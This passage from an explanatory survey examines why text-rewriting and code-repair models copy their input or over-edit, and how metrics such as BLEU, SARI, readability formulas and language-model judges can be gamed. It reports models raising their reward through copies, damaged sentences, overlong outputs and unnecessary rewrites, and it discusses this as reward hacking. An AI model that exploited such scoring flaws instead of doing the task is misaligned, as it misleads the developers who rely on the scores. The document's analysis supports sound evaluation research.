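| Together, α = 0.7 | 23.27 | 26.30 | 4.5% | 17.5% |

At $\alpha = 1$, iBLEU is ordinary BLEU. Tuning on it produced the highest BLEU score and by far the most outputs that barely differed from the input. The four joint settings differ only in $\alpha$, so this is direct evidence that optimising BLEU can make a paraphraser copy more.

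The penalty reduced copying, but at $\alpha = 0.7$ the share of unusable outputs had roughly doubled, and below 0.6 the sentences became "completely incomprehensible". Sun and Zhou found the best balance between 0.7 and 0.9. Throughout that range, the copy of the committee sentence still scores higher than the rewrite. A modern model's output might stay readable at a lower $\alpha$, but it would still lose points for every input word it rightly kept.

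On other data, α values in the same range are enough to rank the copy last. Hosking and Lapata (2021), in *Factorising Meaning and Form for Intent-Preserving Paraphrasing*, used $\alpha = 0.7$ to compare systems that rephrase questions, including a copy baseline. Paralex is a collection of questions from WikiAnswers. Separator is their own model, and the autoencoder is a simpler model trained for comparison.

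| System | Paralex, BLEU | Paralex, iBLEU | Quora, BLEU | Quora, iBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 37.10 | −4.03 | 32.61 | −7.17 |
| Variational autoencoder | 40.26 | 8.35 | 19.36 | 2.96 |
| Separator | 36.36 | 14.84 | 14.70 | 5.84 |

On Quora, copying the input gave the highest BLEU and the lowest iBLEU of any system compared. Human raters found that the autoencoder preserved meaning best but varied the wording least, and that Separator balanced the two better.

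At $\alpha = 0.7$, a copy's iBLEU is negative only if its BLEU is below about 43, as it was on both of these datasets. On the Twitter data that Mao and Lee examined, copying scored 65.26 BLEU, which would give an iBLEU of 15.7. The best published system on that data scored 45.74 BLEU, so its iBLEU would be higher than copying's only if its BLEU against the input were below about 54. The right weight therefore depends on copying's BLEU on the dataset.

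With the subtraction, nonsense can also score higher than a copy. An output that shares no words with the input or the references scores 0, which is above the copy's average on both Paralex and Quora. In a real example of nonsense from Hosking and Lapata, one of the systems they compared produced "How do I spend my virginity?" when given a question about the economic impact of the Brexit referendum.

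### Scoring each change

SARI, which Xu and colleagues introduced for simplification in 2016, gives separate credit for adding, keeping and deleting words. For each run length from one to four, it sorts the n-grams into three groups:

- An added n-gram is in the output but not the input, and counts as correct if it is in the reference.
- A kept n-gram is in both the input and the output, and counts as correct if it is also in the reference.
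- A deleted n-gram is in the input but not the output, and counts as correct if the reference dropped it too.

The score is

$$\text{SARI} = \frac{F_{\text{add}} + F_{\text{keep}} + P_{\text{del}}}{3}$$

where each $F$ balances precision and recall equally, $P_{\text{del}}$ is precision alone, and each term is an average over the four run lengths. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

A copy deletes nothing, so its deletion precision is 0/0, and the programmer has to choose a value. The original program uses 0. A version from Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and software, uses 1, so that an output matching its target exactly can get full marks. The choice decides which committee sentence wins:

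| Output | Added | Kept | Deleted | SARI if 0/0 = 0 | SARI if 0/0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged input | 0 | 0.846 | 0/0 | 28.2 | 61.5 |
| "will start reviewing the new rules" | 0 | 0.735 | 0.430 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| "start" for "commence" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| "cancel" for "commence" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The rewrite scores about 11 points higher than the copy under the original rule and about 23 points lower under the other. It gets no credit for "start reviewing" because neither word is in the reference, and it loses points for dropping "review of". Under both rules, an output with a single wrong word in the right place scores higher than the rewrite.

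The discrepancy has confused users of the metric. On Hugging Face's site, the user annadmitrieva reported in *Differences between this metric and SARI from the EASSE library* that the same unchanged sentence scored 21.9 with EASSE, another evaluation library, and 55.2 with the Hugging Face version. The difference of 33.3 points is a third of the scale, which is what changing the deletion term from 0 to 1 would produce. A published SARI score for a copy baseline is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the program used to compute it.

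### SARI as a reward

Zhang and Lapata (2017), in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used SARI to train a model that had been copying. Their main dataset was Newsela, news articles that professional editors had rewritten for children. About 73% of the words in the Newsela references came from the input, and 83% in their Wikipedia data. A neural model trained to predict these references often repeated the input or made only trivial changes. They then trained it further with the reward

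$$r = r_{\text{simple}} + 0.25\, r_{\text{meaning}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{fluent}}$$

The meaning term is the cosine similarity between vectors for the input and the output, so an exact copy gets the maximum of 1. The fluency term is the typical probability per word that a language model trained on simple sentences assigns to the output. Only the simplicity term discourages copying:

$$r_{\text{simple}} = 0.1\,\text{SARI}(x, o, y) + 0.9\,\text{SARI}(x, y, o)$$

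Here $y$ is the reference. The second part swaps the output and the reference, so it scores the reference as if the output were the right answer. Zhang and Lapata did this because each training sentence had only one reference, often a noisy one, and ordinary SARI would reward the model for reproducing that reference's accidental wording.

The swap also changes what the deletion term measures. It becomes the share of the reference's deletions that the output also made. In the committee example, the reference deleted "commence" and so did the rewrite, which scores 57.9 on the swapped version. The copy scores 28.2, whichever value the program gives 0/0. But deleting extra words can't lower this term, although it can lower the credit for words kept. That may help explain how the trained model's edits changed on Newsela:

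| Edits per sentence | Trained on references | After SARI-based reward | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 5.96 | 8.53 | 10.26 |
| Substitutions | 1.69 | 1.37 | 3.44 |
| Insertions | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Moved phrases | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

The model copied less of its input, almost entirely by deleting words. It substituted fewer words than before, although the human editors substituted more than twice as many. Still, raters' average score for simplicity rose from 2.56 to 3.10 on a five-point scale, while their scores for fluency and preservation of meaning hardly changed.

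On one Wikipedia dataset, the same training lowered BLEU from 88.85 to 77.18 and raised SARI from 35.66 to 37.08, so a developer selecting by BLEU would have kept the earlier model.

SARI was not a reliable measure of quality either. Hybrid, an older system, had the highest SARI on Newsela but the lowest overall human rating. It deleted about ten words per sentence and substituted almost none. Given a sentence about "one major hitch" in education, it produced "one hitch the purpose is to develop citizens."

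### Damaged sentences that score well

In *LENS*, Maddela, Dou and colleagues (2022) tested how metrics score sentences that nobody should prefer to a human simplification. For 60 recent Wikipedia sentences, they compared human simplifications with unchanged copies and three kinds of damaged copy: one with 10% of the words missing, one with 5% scrambled, and one with a full stop inserted in the middle.

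SARI gave the unchanged copies a low score, as intended, but it gave all three kinds of damaged copy higher scores. BERTScore, which compares word meanings, ranked some unchanged or damaged copies above the human simplifications. If either score were the reward, a model could increase its reward by damaging its output or by copying the input unchanged.

SARI penalised copies much more heavily than people did. In a separate set of ratings, annotators gave 24 systems' versions of 100 sentences a single quality score from 0 to 100.

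| System | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Best human simplifications | 86.69 |
| Zhang and Lapata's model | 77.18 |
| Unchanged input | 76.81 |
| Translation system tuned on SARI | 73.66 |
| Scrambled input | 35.17 |

The unchanged input ranked 13th of 24. A single rating covers simplicity, grammar and meaning, so a copy gets credit for the last two. Even so, the ratings suggest that the system tuned on SARI often left readers worse off than no simplification, and that the model trained with SARI in its reward was barely better than leaving the text unchanged on these Wikipedia sentences.

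Maddela and colleagues used these ratings to train LENS, a neural network that scores an output by comparing it with the input and each reference, then keeps the highest score. LENS ranked the human simplifications first and the unchanged copies above the damaged ones. Its training data included human ratings of both copied and scrambled sentences, which the quality-estimation metrics for translation probably lacked.

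For the 60 newer sentences, the researchers considered pairs of simplifications that all the raters had put in the same order and whose ratings differed by more than five points. Their correlations imply that LENS ordered about 67% of the pairs correctly, SARI 57%, BERTScore 56% and BLEU 48%. Even LENS therefore got about a third of these fairly clear cases wrong. *Simplify-This* also found that prompted models could score well on LENS while often returning the input unchanged, which fits the metric's tolerance of copies.

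### Readability formulas

A readability formula seems to avoid the problem of references altogether, and a copy can't improve on the input's own score. The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, or FKGL, estimates the American school grade needed to read a text:

$$\text{FKGL} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The committee sentence has 12 words and 17 syllables, so its grade level is 5.8. A full stop after "review" turns it into "The committee will commence the review. Of the new rules on Monday." The grade level falls to 3.5, even though the text is harder to read.

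Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, made changes like this to the output of a version of Zhang and Lapata's model with an extra component for replacing difficult words. They placed the full stops at random and averaged the results over 100 trials. BLEU and SARI range from 0 to 100 here.

| Change to the outputs | FKGL | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
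| None | 5.02 | 23.7 | 36.3 |
| A random full stop in 10% of sentences | 4.54 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| A random full stop in every sentence | 1.42 | 19.5 | 36.1 |
| The same, with the longest word replaced by "the" | 0.16 | 17.1 | 36.0 |

Damaging a tenth of the sentences was enough to give this model the best FKGL of the three systems the researchers discuss in detail, and it already had the best BLEU and SARI. Heavier damage lowered BLEU but barely changed SARI. Nearly all of the SARI score came from its deletion term, which a stray full stop hardly affects. That term was 0.97 or higher for single words and four-word runs, while the other two terms were below 0.12. Reporting several metrics together therefore gives little protection when the developer cares most about the one that is easiest to game.

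### A penalty for exact copies

A developer can also keep a flawed metric and subtract a fixed amount when the output is a copy. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, did this with SARI. They knew that SARI agrees poorly with human judgement, but Catalan has no simplification metric that works without references. For an input $x$, an output $o$ and a reference $y$, their reward was

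$$R = P_{\text{len}} \cdot \max(S - P_{\text{copy}},\, 0)$$

Here $S$ is the SARI score on a scale from 0 to 1. The copy penalty $P_{\text{copy}}$ is 0.5 if the output is identical to the input and the reference differs from the input, and 0 otherwise. The condition on the reference avoids penalising a model for copying a sentence that the annotator also left unchanged.

The length factor $P_{\text{len}}$ dealt with a different problem. The model, IberianLLM, often failed to stop and kept writing until it reached the length limit. These overlong outputs often scored higher on SARI than the same outputs cut short. The extra text made it more likely that some words would match the reference, and this could outweigh the loss on deletion. If $\Delta L$ is the number of words by which the output exceeds the reference, and $L_{\text{ref}}$ the length of the reference, the factor is

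$$P_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta L \le 5 \\ e^{-4\,\Delta L / L_{\text{ref}}} & \text{if } \Delta L > 5 \end{cases}$$

The penalty starts abruptly. With a 12-word reference, a 17-word output receives the full reward, while an 18-word output receives only 14% of it. During training with GRPO, the share of outputs that triggered the penalty fell from almost half to between 0 and 5%.

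The researchers trained the model on ASSET, an English simplification dataset, and separately on machine translations of ASSET into Catalan and Spanish. They then tested each version in Catalan, on translated ASSET sentences and on iDEM, a collection of simplifications by experts.

| Training data | SARI on ASSET | SARI on iDEM |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.75 | 43.31 |
| Catalan | 50.42 | 42.82 |
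| Spanish | 49.77 | 42.47 |
| English | 50.41 | 44.50 |

All three versions improved on ASSET, but only training on the original English data gave a statistically significant improvement on iDEM. The iDEM result is more trustworthy because some ASSET input sentences may have appeared in both the training and test data with different references. Each version was trained only once, so another run might change their order.

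These scores also don't show whether readers would prefer the new outputs, since SARI was both the main part of the reward and the test metric. The drop in overlong outputs is better evidence of improvement because it doesn't depend on SARI. The researchers didn't isolate the effect of the copy penalty by training a version without it. They had also already removed training pairs in which the reference was nearly identical to the input, which may itself have reduced copying.

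A penalty for exact copies is also easy to avoid by changing one word. In the committee example, an unchanged sentence would score 0.12 or 0, depending on how the program handles 0/0. Replacing "commence" with "cancel" would score 0.67, compared with 0.39 for the rewrite. The penalty that Wang and colleagues used for unchanged search queries can be avoided in the same way. The language check that Liu and colleagues added for translation is harder to avoid, because an English sentence with one word changed is still in English rather than Chinese. Simplification and error correction have no equivalent check.

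A penalty that grew with similarity to the input would discourage copying, but, like iBLEU, it would also lower a model's score for correctly keeping words from the input.

### Learned metrics and language-model judges

A metric that compares meanings should distinguish "start" from "cancel", so researchers increasingly use learned metrics or ask a language model to judge the output. Rewriting tasks are harder to score because staying close to the input is partly desirable. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), a benchmark for removing offensive language from text in nine languages, gives more weight to similarity with the reference than with the input, because offensive wording may need substantial changes. Yet its human annotators seemed to care more about preserving the original meaning than about matching the reference.

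Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues (2025), in *DETECT*, built a learned metric for German simplification without human ratings to train on. Three small language models scored the training examples for simplicity ($S$), preservation of meaning ($M$) and fluency ($F$), each from 0 to 100. Their formula for the total is

$$\text{Total} = \begin{cases} \min(M, S, F) & \text{if the lowest score is below 25} \\ 0.4M + 0.4S + 0.2F & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

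This could punish copying severely, but only if the judge is strict about simplicity. Suppose an unchanged sentence gets 100 for both meaning and fluency. Its total would be 24 with a simplicity score of 24, but 70 with a simplicity score of 25.

The judges in the study probably weren't strict enough. Their scores for simplicity and meaning had a correlation of 0.82, compared with only 0.25 for three human experts. A judge that tends to rate a sentence as simple whenever it preserves the meaning will score copies too highly. The judges also gave scores between 40 and 100 to some outputs that the experts had scored below 20, and they didn't always penalise invented content. Korobeynikova and colleagues included an unchanged sentence among the four test cases they used to refine the judges' instructions, but they did this with GPT-4o, a much larger model than the judges.

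The resulting metric still correlated better with the experts' total scores (0.64) than BERTScore (0.55), BLEU (0.32) or SARI (0.14).

In error correction, the evidence suggests that judges perform better on heavy rewriting. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* introduces SURE, a learned metric, and compares metrics on pairs of corrections that people had ranked. The table shows how often each metric agreed with people. The traditional systems make local edits, and the rewriting systems rephrase more freely.

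| Metric | Two traditional systems | One of each | Two rewriting systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERRANT | 53.8% | 39.8% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 54.7% | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| SURE | 60.4% | 73.3% | 58.1% |

GPT-4.1-mini agreed with people fairly often when comparing a correction from a rewriting system with one from a traditional system, but little more than chance when both came from the same kind of system. A judge that preferred the more heavily edited sentence could produce a similar pattern if people usually preferred the rewriting systems' corrections. These figures don't rule out a bias towards over-editing, which would matter if a developer used the judge as a reward.

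SURE's training directly discourages copying. The network learns to predict which of two corrections is better and whether a correction removes each marked error in the input, and a copy removes none of them. However, every training sentence contained at least two errors, so the training data included no case where the best correction was no change, and SURE may undervalue leaving a correct sentence alone.

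The researchers also trained SURE with and without examples of free rewriting. Including them raised its correlation with human judgements of whole systems by 0.01 to 0.03. On individual sentences, its accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points on one set of human judgements and stayed about the same on the other. The differences are small, but they suggest that training a metric to accept rewrites can make it slightly worse at judging minimal edits.

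The way researchers validate a judge can hide either bias. *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (2025) chose its panel of language-model judges for simplification partly by checking whether they scored larger models higher, assuming that larger models simplify better. If larger models also edit more, a judge that favours heavy editing would pass this check. A more direct test would give the judge an unchanged sentence, a good rewrite and a version with one wrong word, like the committee examples.

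A judge also needs to be told how much change the task calls for. *German4All* (2025), which covers rewriting German texts for different reading levels, found that its judge tended to rate a text's complexity rather than its fit with the intended level. Such a judge could mark down a text that already suited its readers and needed no change. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) addresses this by showing the judge an example document for each editing policy, with the original, a simplified version that follows the policy and a list of the edits. A light edit can then count as a success under one policy and as too little under another.

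## Other causes of copying, and overlap rewards that did not produce it

A model that copies its input and scores well on BLEU may have learned to copy for reasons other than BLEU. To blame the metric, a researcher has to show that it influenced the model's training or selection, and that the model would have copied less without it. Some models copy heavily even though no overlap metric was used in their training.

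### Models that start out copying

Developers often build translation systems from pretrained models. One such model, mBART, was trained to reconstruct whole passages from versions with some words hidden, so most of its output was copied from its input. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation*, cite estimates that this kind of pretraining involves copying about 65% of tokens, while translation involves copying fewer than 10%. To test whether the copying carries over into translation, they trained two English–German systems on the same 4.5 million sentence pairs, one starting from mBART and the other from random weights.

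They measured copying in two ways, leaving out punctuation:

$$\text{Copying ratio} = \frac{\text{copied words}}{\text{all words in the output}}, \qquad \text{Copying error rate} = \frac{\text{copied words missing from the reference}}{\text{copied words}}$$

Names and numbers often stay the same in translation, so the right copying ratio isn't zero.

| | Copying ratio | Copying error rate | BLEU |
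|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 8.5% | – | – |
| Random start | 9.3% | 17.4% | 28.3 |
| Pretrained start | 10.8% | 27.6% | 29.4 |

Multiplying the two measures shows that wrongly copied words rose from 1.6% to 3.0% of the output, while correctly copied words stayed at just under 8%. Nearly all the extra copying was therefore wrong, at least when judged against a single reference. Much of it involved proper nouns. In one sentence, the system that started from mBART left the English word "Marshal" in a German title.

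BLEU can't explain the difference, because both systems were trained to predict the words of the references, and the researchers kept the checkpoint that best predicted held-out translations, not the one with the highest BLEU. The starting weights may not account for the whole gap, since the two training runs also differed in batch size, learning rate and other settings. The early checkpoints are stronger evidence that the starting weights mattered. After 100 training steps, the system that started from mBART copied 89% of its words and the other copied none. The first then gradually copied less, while the second picked up copying from its training data.

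Liu and colleagues reduced copying in translation by multiplying the probability of every word that occurred in the source by a fixed factor. They chose 0.7 because it gave the best BLEU on development data, and the copying error rate on the test set fell from 27.6% to 16.8%. An English word left in a German sentence rarely matches the reference, so copying usually lowers a translation's BLEU score.

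Pretraining for summarisation can also include copying, but may not need to. In *ARMAN*, Salemi, Kebriaei and colleagues (2021) pretrained Persian summarisers and found no benefit from letting the model copy pieces of the input into its summary.

### Translation without translated examples

Copying can be much more severe in unsupervised translation, where a system learns from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated pairs. *On the Copying Problem of Unsupervised NMT* (Liu, Chronopoulou and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the two training tasks. In one, the model restores a damaged sentence in its original language, which is mostly copying. In the other, called back-translation, the model translates an English sentence into German, translates that German back into English, and learns from how closely the result matches the original.

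A model trained with back-translation can reconstruct an English sentence perfectly by returning it unchanged as the "German" translation and then copying it again. On Multi30K, a small collection of image captions in English, German and French, the training loss fell quickly while the copying ratio rose. The finished systems copied between 83% and 89% of their words, and none reached a BLEU score of 0.3 out of 100.

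Liu and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise a language from the model's first step in generating a sentence, and penalised the model when that step looked like the wrong language. At the best penalty weight, copying fell to 5–12% and BLEU rose to 28–43. Only the penalty weight changed between these runs, so the original training objective must have allowed the copying.

On larger datasets, the copying ratio depended heavily on the language paired with English:

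| Language | Ordinary training | With the language penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 11% | 11% |
| German | 18% | 19% |
| French | 23% | 25% |
| Chinese | 29% | 24% |
| Kazakh | 57% | 42% |
| Gujarati | 68% | 52% |

Kazakh and Gujarati are distant from English, but they also had only 3 to 4 million sentences, compared with 50 million for Russian, German and French, so the table can't show whether distance or lack of data explains the copying. Distance can't be the only cause, because the worst copying was on Multi30K, between English and its close relatives. The penalty didn't solve the problem for Kazakh and Gujarati, where BLEU never exceeded 3.6.

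The network's design also contributed to copying. These systems use the same weights to represent the words they read and write in both languages, so they can produce a word from either language at any point. Once they produce one English word, another becomes more likely. Separate output layers for each language would prevent this, but they add parameters and can make it harder for the model to share knowledge between languages.

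Back-translation uses no overlap metric, but its loss is also a proxy that copying can satisfy. Copying may therefore still be reward hacking in a broader sense, even when BLEU is not the cause.

### Copies in the data and in the network

A model can learn to copy directly from its training data. If the German side of a dataset contains sentences left in English, a model trained to predict that side learns that copying is sometimes correct. In the test set that Liu, Wang and colleagues used, 9 of the 3,003 human translations shared more than half their words with the source. The system with a random start produced 20 such translations, and the one with a pretrained start produced 50. Copies in the training data might help explain why both systems exceeded the human figure, but they can't by themselves explain the difference between the systems, which learned from the same sentence pairs.

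In editing tasks, a copy in the data may be correct, since some sentences need no change. Deleting every unchanged pair could remove the examples from which a model learns when to leave a sentence alone. A model can also learn to copy from pairs that do contain changes, as Zhang and Lapata's model did from its simplification references before they added a reward.

A built-in copy mechanism can also cause copying. Choi and colleagues changed how much their summarisers copied just by changing which words the mechanism learned to copy. The summariser of Kryściński and colleagues had both a copy mechanism and a ROUGE reward, so someone who examined only the finished system could easily have blamed the reward for all of its copying.

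### Changing one thing at a time

The clearest way to test a metric is to change only the reward. Sun and Zhou came close to this with their paraphraser, which produced far more near-copies when they tuned it on ordinary BLEU than on iBLEU.

To test whether low reference coverage discourages edits, researchers can change only the number of references, as Choshen and Abend did when they re-ranked the same candidate corrections against more references. Changing only the starting model tests whether copying comes from that model. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarisers copied whole sentences much less when they started from a supervised model, although the later training still used human choices as the reward.

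Another useful control replaces the reward with random numbers. If a behaviour also appears under this reward, the training procedure or the starting model can produce it without the metric.

The amount of copying an overlap reward adds can also depend on how often the starting model already copies. If one starting model copies 20% of the time and another 1%, a reward that multiplies the odds of copying by six raises the first to 60% and the second to about 6%. The reward adds 40 percentage points for one and about 5 for the other, so an experiment with a single starting model can't show how much copying the reward causes in general. Training both models with and without the reward would show how the reward and the starting model's tendency to copy interact.

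### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

Chang and colleagues' BLEUBERI method is the main case in which training on BLEU did not visibly damage a modern language model. The task was general instruction following, which includes answering questions, writing and explaining.

They first tested how well BLEU predicts people's preferences. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and kept to cases where the user had preferred one answer. The predicted preference was the answer with the higher BLEU score against references written by other language models. Random guesses would match the users' preferences half the time.

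| Method of choosing | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| The longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

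The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the largest reward model, which would put BLEU even closer. Using five good references instead of one helped by at most about two points, while the choice of model to write a single reference mattered much more. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, so they may have contained many words that neither answer could match. BLEU scores also matched human judgements poorly on mathematics, where correct answers can look very different.

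For training, Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, each with a reference. People had written a little under half of the references and language models the rest. The researchers kept the 5,000 prompts on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores, which they called the hardest, and trained on them with GRPO. For comparison, they trained the same models with the smaller reward model, with random rewards, and by supervised learning, which imitates the references directly. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results on four benchmarks. These are the average scores:

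| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

(Llama had already had one round of supervised training before these experiments, because it could barely follow instructions without it.)

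Training with a random reward barely changed the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, which shows that the BLEU score itself helped. Training with BLEU also gave results close to those of the reward model on the 7-billion-parameter model. But BLEU's lead over supervised learning disappeared on both Qwen models when the supervised versions trained for as many steps. The results show that BLEU can work as a reward, but they don't show that it makes better use of the references than supervised learning does.

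Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the reward-model version's in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second judge preferred the reward-model version's answer in the remaining 47.5%. On an automatic check of factual claims, the BLEU-trained model did best on two of three datasets and tied with the reward-model version on the third.

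The training did make the Qwen models overuse "Certainly!", which began 27% of the larger model's answers and 52% of the smaller one's but appeared in fewer than 1% of the references. Using the word would not normally raise BLEU. The versions trained with the reward model similarly overused "Sure!", and Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency left over from Qwen's pretraining. A habit that appears while a model trains on BLEU can evidently have another cause, and the same may be true of copying.

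Copying the prompt would probably have received almost no reward in this experiment. Suppose a 15-word question has a 150-word reference. The brevity penalty is $e^{1-150/15} = e^{-9}$, or about 0.0001, so the copied question would score at most about 0.01 out of 100 even if every word matched. Most questions also share few long word sequences with their answers. Copying also scored badly on the MSCOCO captions, though it scored very well on the Twitter paraphrases.

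Copying could still earn a reward when the prompt contains a passage to correct. But the training set probably included few such prompts, because an answer that keeps most of a passage tends to have a high BLEU score from the start, and the researchers selected prompts with low scores. This explanation is inferred from the formula and the data selection and is not a finding of the paper.

The choice of training prompts made a large difference. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, BLEU training on the hardest prompts brought Qwen2.5-7B to 45.3, while training on the easiest left it at 33.4, slightly below its untrained score. Editing tasks resemble the easy prompts in that the first attempt already overlaps heavily with the reference. BLEUBERI's success is therefore weak evidence that BLEU would be safe for correction or simplification. Running the same training on those tasks and counting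 how often the model copies its input would show whether it is.

### Small repairs to students' programs

It is sometimes appropriate for BLEU to score an output higher for staying close to the input. In *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5*, Shirafuji, Rahman and colleagues (2023) wanted to correct beginners' Python programs without replacing them, because a student learns little from a working program that looks nothing like the original. They collected 58,362 pairs from a programming site, each containing a failed submission and the same student's later solution.

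Returning the faulty program unchanged scored 90.80 BLEU. An older type of neural network, which the researchers trained for comparison, scored 88.67. They attribute its lower score to unnecessary edits that took programs further from the students' solutions. These edits were a real fault, but the network still repaired 62.58% of the programs within 100 attempts, while copying repaired none.

Edit distance, the number of characters changed, has to be read alongside the repair rate:

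| Method | Programs repaired | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Return the faulty program | 0% | 0 |
| Older neural network, 100 attempts | 62.58% | 13.36 |
| CodeT5, 100 attempts | 91.95% | 8.54 |
| Substitute the most similar correct program on file | 100% | 37.50 |

Copying gets the best possible score on edit distance, and substitution does on repairs, but neither helps a student find the mistake. CodeT5, a language model pretrained on code, comes closest to what the researchers wanted. For comparison, the students' own corrections in the test set had an average edit distance of 11.34.

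The system generates 100 candidates, runs each against hidden tests, and suggests the working program that is closest to the student's. This best-of-n selection favours small edits, but it can't select a copy of the student's faulty program because that program fails the tests.

Average edit distance can also make a weak system look better than it is. Among successful repairs, the older network's edits averaged 7.10 characters and CodeT5's averaged 8.31. The older network had mostly failed on programs that needed longer repairs, so those programs weren't counted in its average. A fair comparison would use only programs that both systems repaired.

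### Language models that rewrite working code

Language models now often change too much code, even when they fix the bug. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, tested this by planting one or two small errors in 400 short Python functions. The smallest sufficient repair was therefore known in advance, and for half the functions it consisted of changing a single token. They measured unnecessary editing as

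$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

where $C$ is the faulty code, $G$ the known repair, $M$ the model's version, and $d$ the number of token edits divided by the length of the longer text. An unchanged copy has a slightly negative $E$, which looks like an excellent result. The researchers avoid this trap by calculating $E$ only for repairs that pass the tests.

In one case, a one-line change was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code for handling missing values. Both versions passed the same tests. GPT-5.5, at high reasoning effort, repaired 82% of the functions but had an average $E$ of 0.299, more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Asking models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" lowered the average $E$ from 0.195 to 0.131 across 50 combinations of model and settings. The share of functions repaired also rose by 2.3 percentage points,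 so much of the extra editing was evidently unnecessary.

A high value of $E$ doesn't always mean that a repair contains unnecessary edits. One annotator examined 100 working repairs with high values of $E$ and found that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were reasonable alternatives and 4 were unclear. Separately, three developers compared pairs of repairs and judged which was easier to review. $E$ matched the majority's choice in 95% of the cases they decided.

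Unnecessary edits can also break behaviour that the tests don't cover. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a Java program that needed one check for missing data before reading a status code. A language model added six checks in different places, and the program passed its tests. But one of these checks could make the program skip a time field and then read part of it as the status code, producing a wrong position record.

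Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, isolated the effect of the reward on this behaviour by training the same models with GRPO on the same data, with the same settings and number of steps, but with two different rewards. One reward depended only on passing the tests. The other was also reduced slightly when a working repair was larger than the model's other working repairs for the same program. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on Python and on Verilog, a hardware design language. A "precise" repair passes the tests and edits no more lines than the reference repair.

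| Reward | Python, repaired | Python, precise | Verilog, repaired | Verilog, precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Training for correctness alone made the model better at repairing code and much more likely to rewrite it. Adding the edit penalty reversed the increase in rewriting without reducing the repair rate. This is strong evidence that a reward can change how much a model edits, in this case by not penalising large edits.

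The penalty didn't encourage copying because it applied only to working repairs, and a failed repair earned nothing. With the weight used for Python, a working repair kept at least 95% of its reward however large its edits were. Such a small penalty can still have a strong effect under GRPO, as one did on copied search queries. This can happen when every repair in a group works, so their rewards differ only because of the size of their edits. Heavier penalties did some damage, and in one setting the Python repair rate fell to 85.1%, below that of the untrained model.

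Zhu and colleagues used a simpler rule to train a small Qwen model. A working repair earns $0.1 - E$ and a failed one earns −0.2. On types of bug that the model hadn't seen in training, rewarding correctness alone gave a repair rate of 73.5% and an average $E$ of 0.189, while this rule gave 78.2% and 0.050. An unchanged copy always fails, so it earns more than a working repair with an $E$ above 0.3. A model that could repair code only by rewriting most of it would therefore earn more by returning the code unchanged. This model's working repairs usually had an $E$ well below 0.3.

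Training a model to imitate minimal repairs worked less well. The model fixed 93.2% of bugs of familiar types but only 45.8% of bugs of unfamiliar types.

Asking for small changes can also make repairs less likely to succeed. In the experiments by Ke and colleagues, telling the older GPT-4 to make minimal changes raised its share of precise Verilog repairs from 2.3% to 22.1%, but lowered its overall repair rate from 69.5% to 56.0%.

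### Editing arguments as people do

Unlike code, most writing can't be checked by running tests. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a model to make online arguments more appropriate, for example by toning down insults or clarifying the reasoning. The model suggests separate edits that the writer can accept or reject. The researchers wanted each edit to make sense on its own and keep the writer's meaning, as human edits usually do.

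Three automatic checks decide whether an edit counts as human-like. The edited sentence must stay similar in meaning to the original, it must be at least as fluent, and the sequence of kept, deleted and added words must resemble the sequences in a large collection of human revisions. If $a$ is the argument and $E$ the set of suggested edits, the reward is

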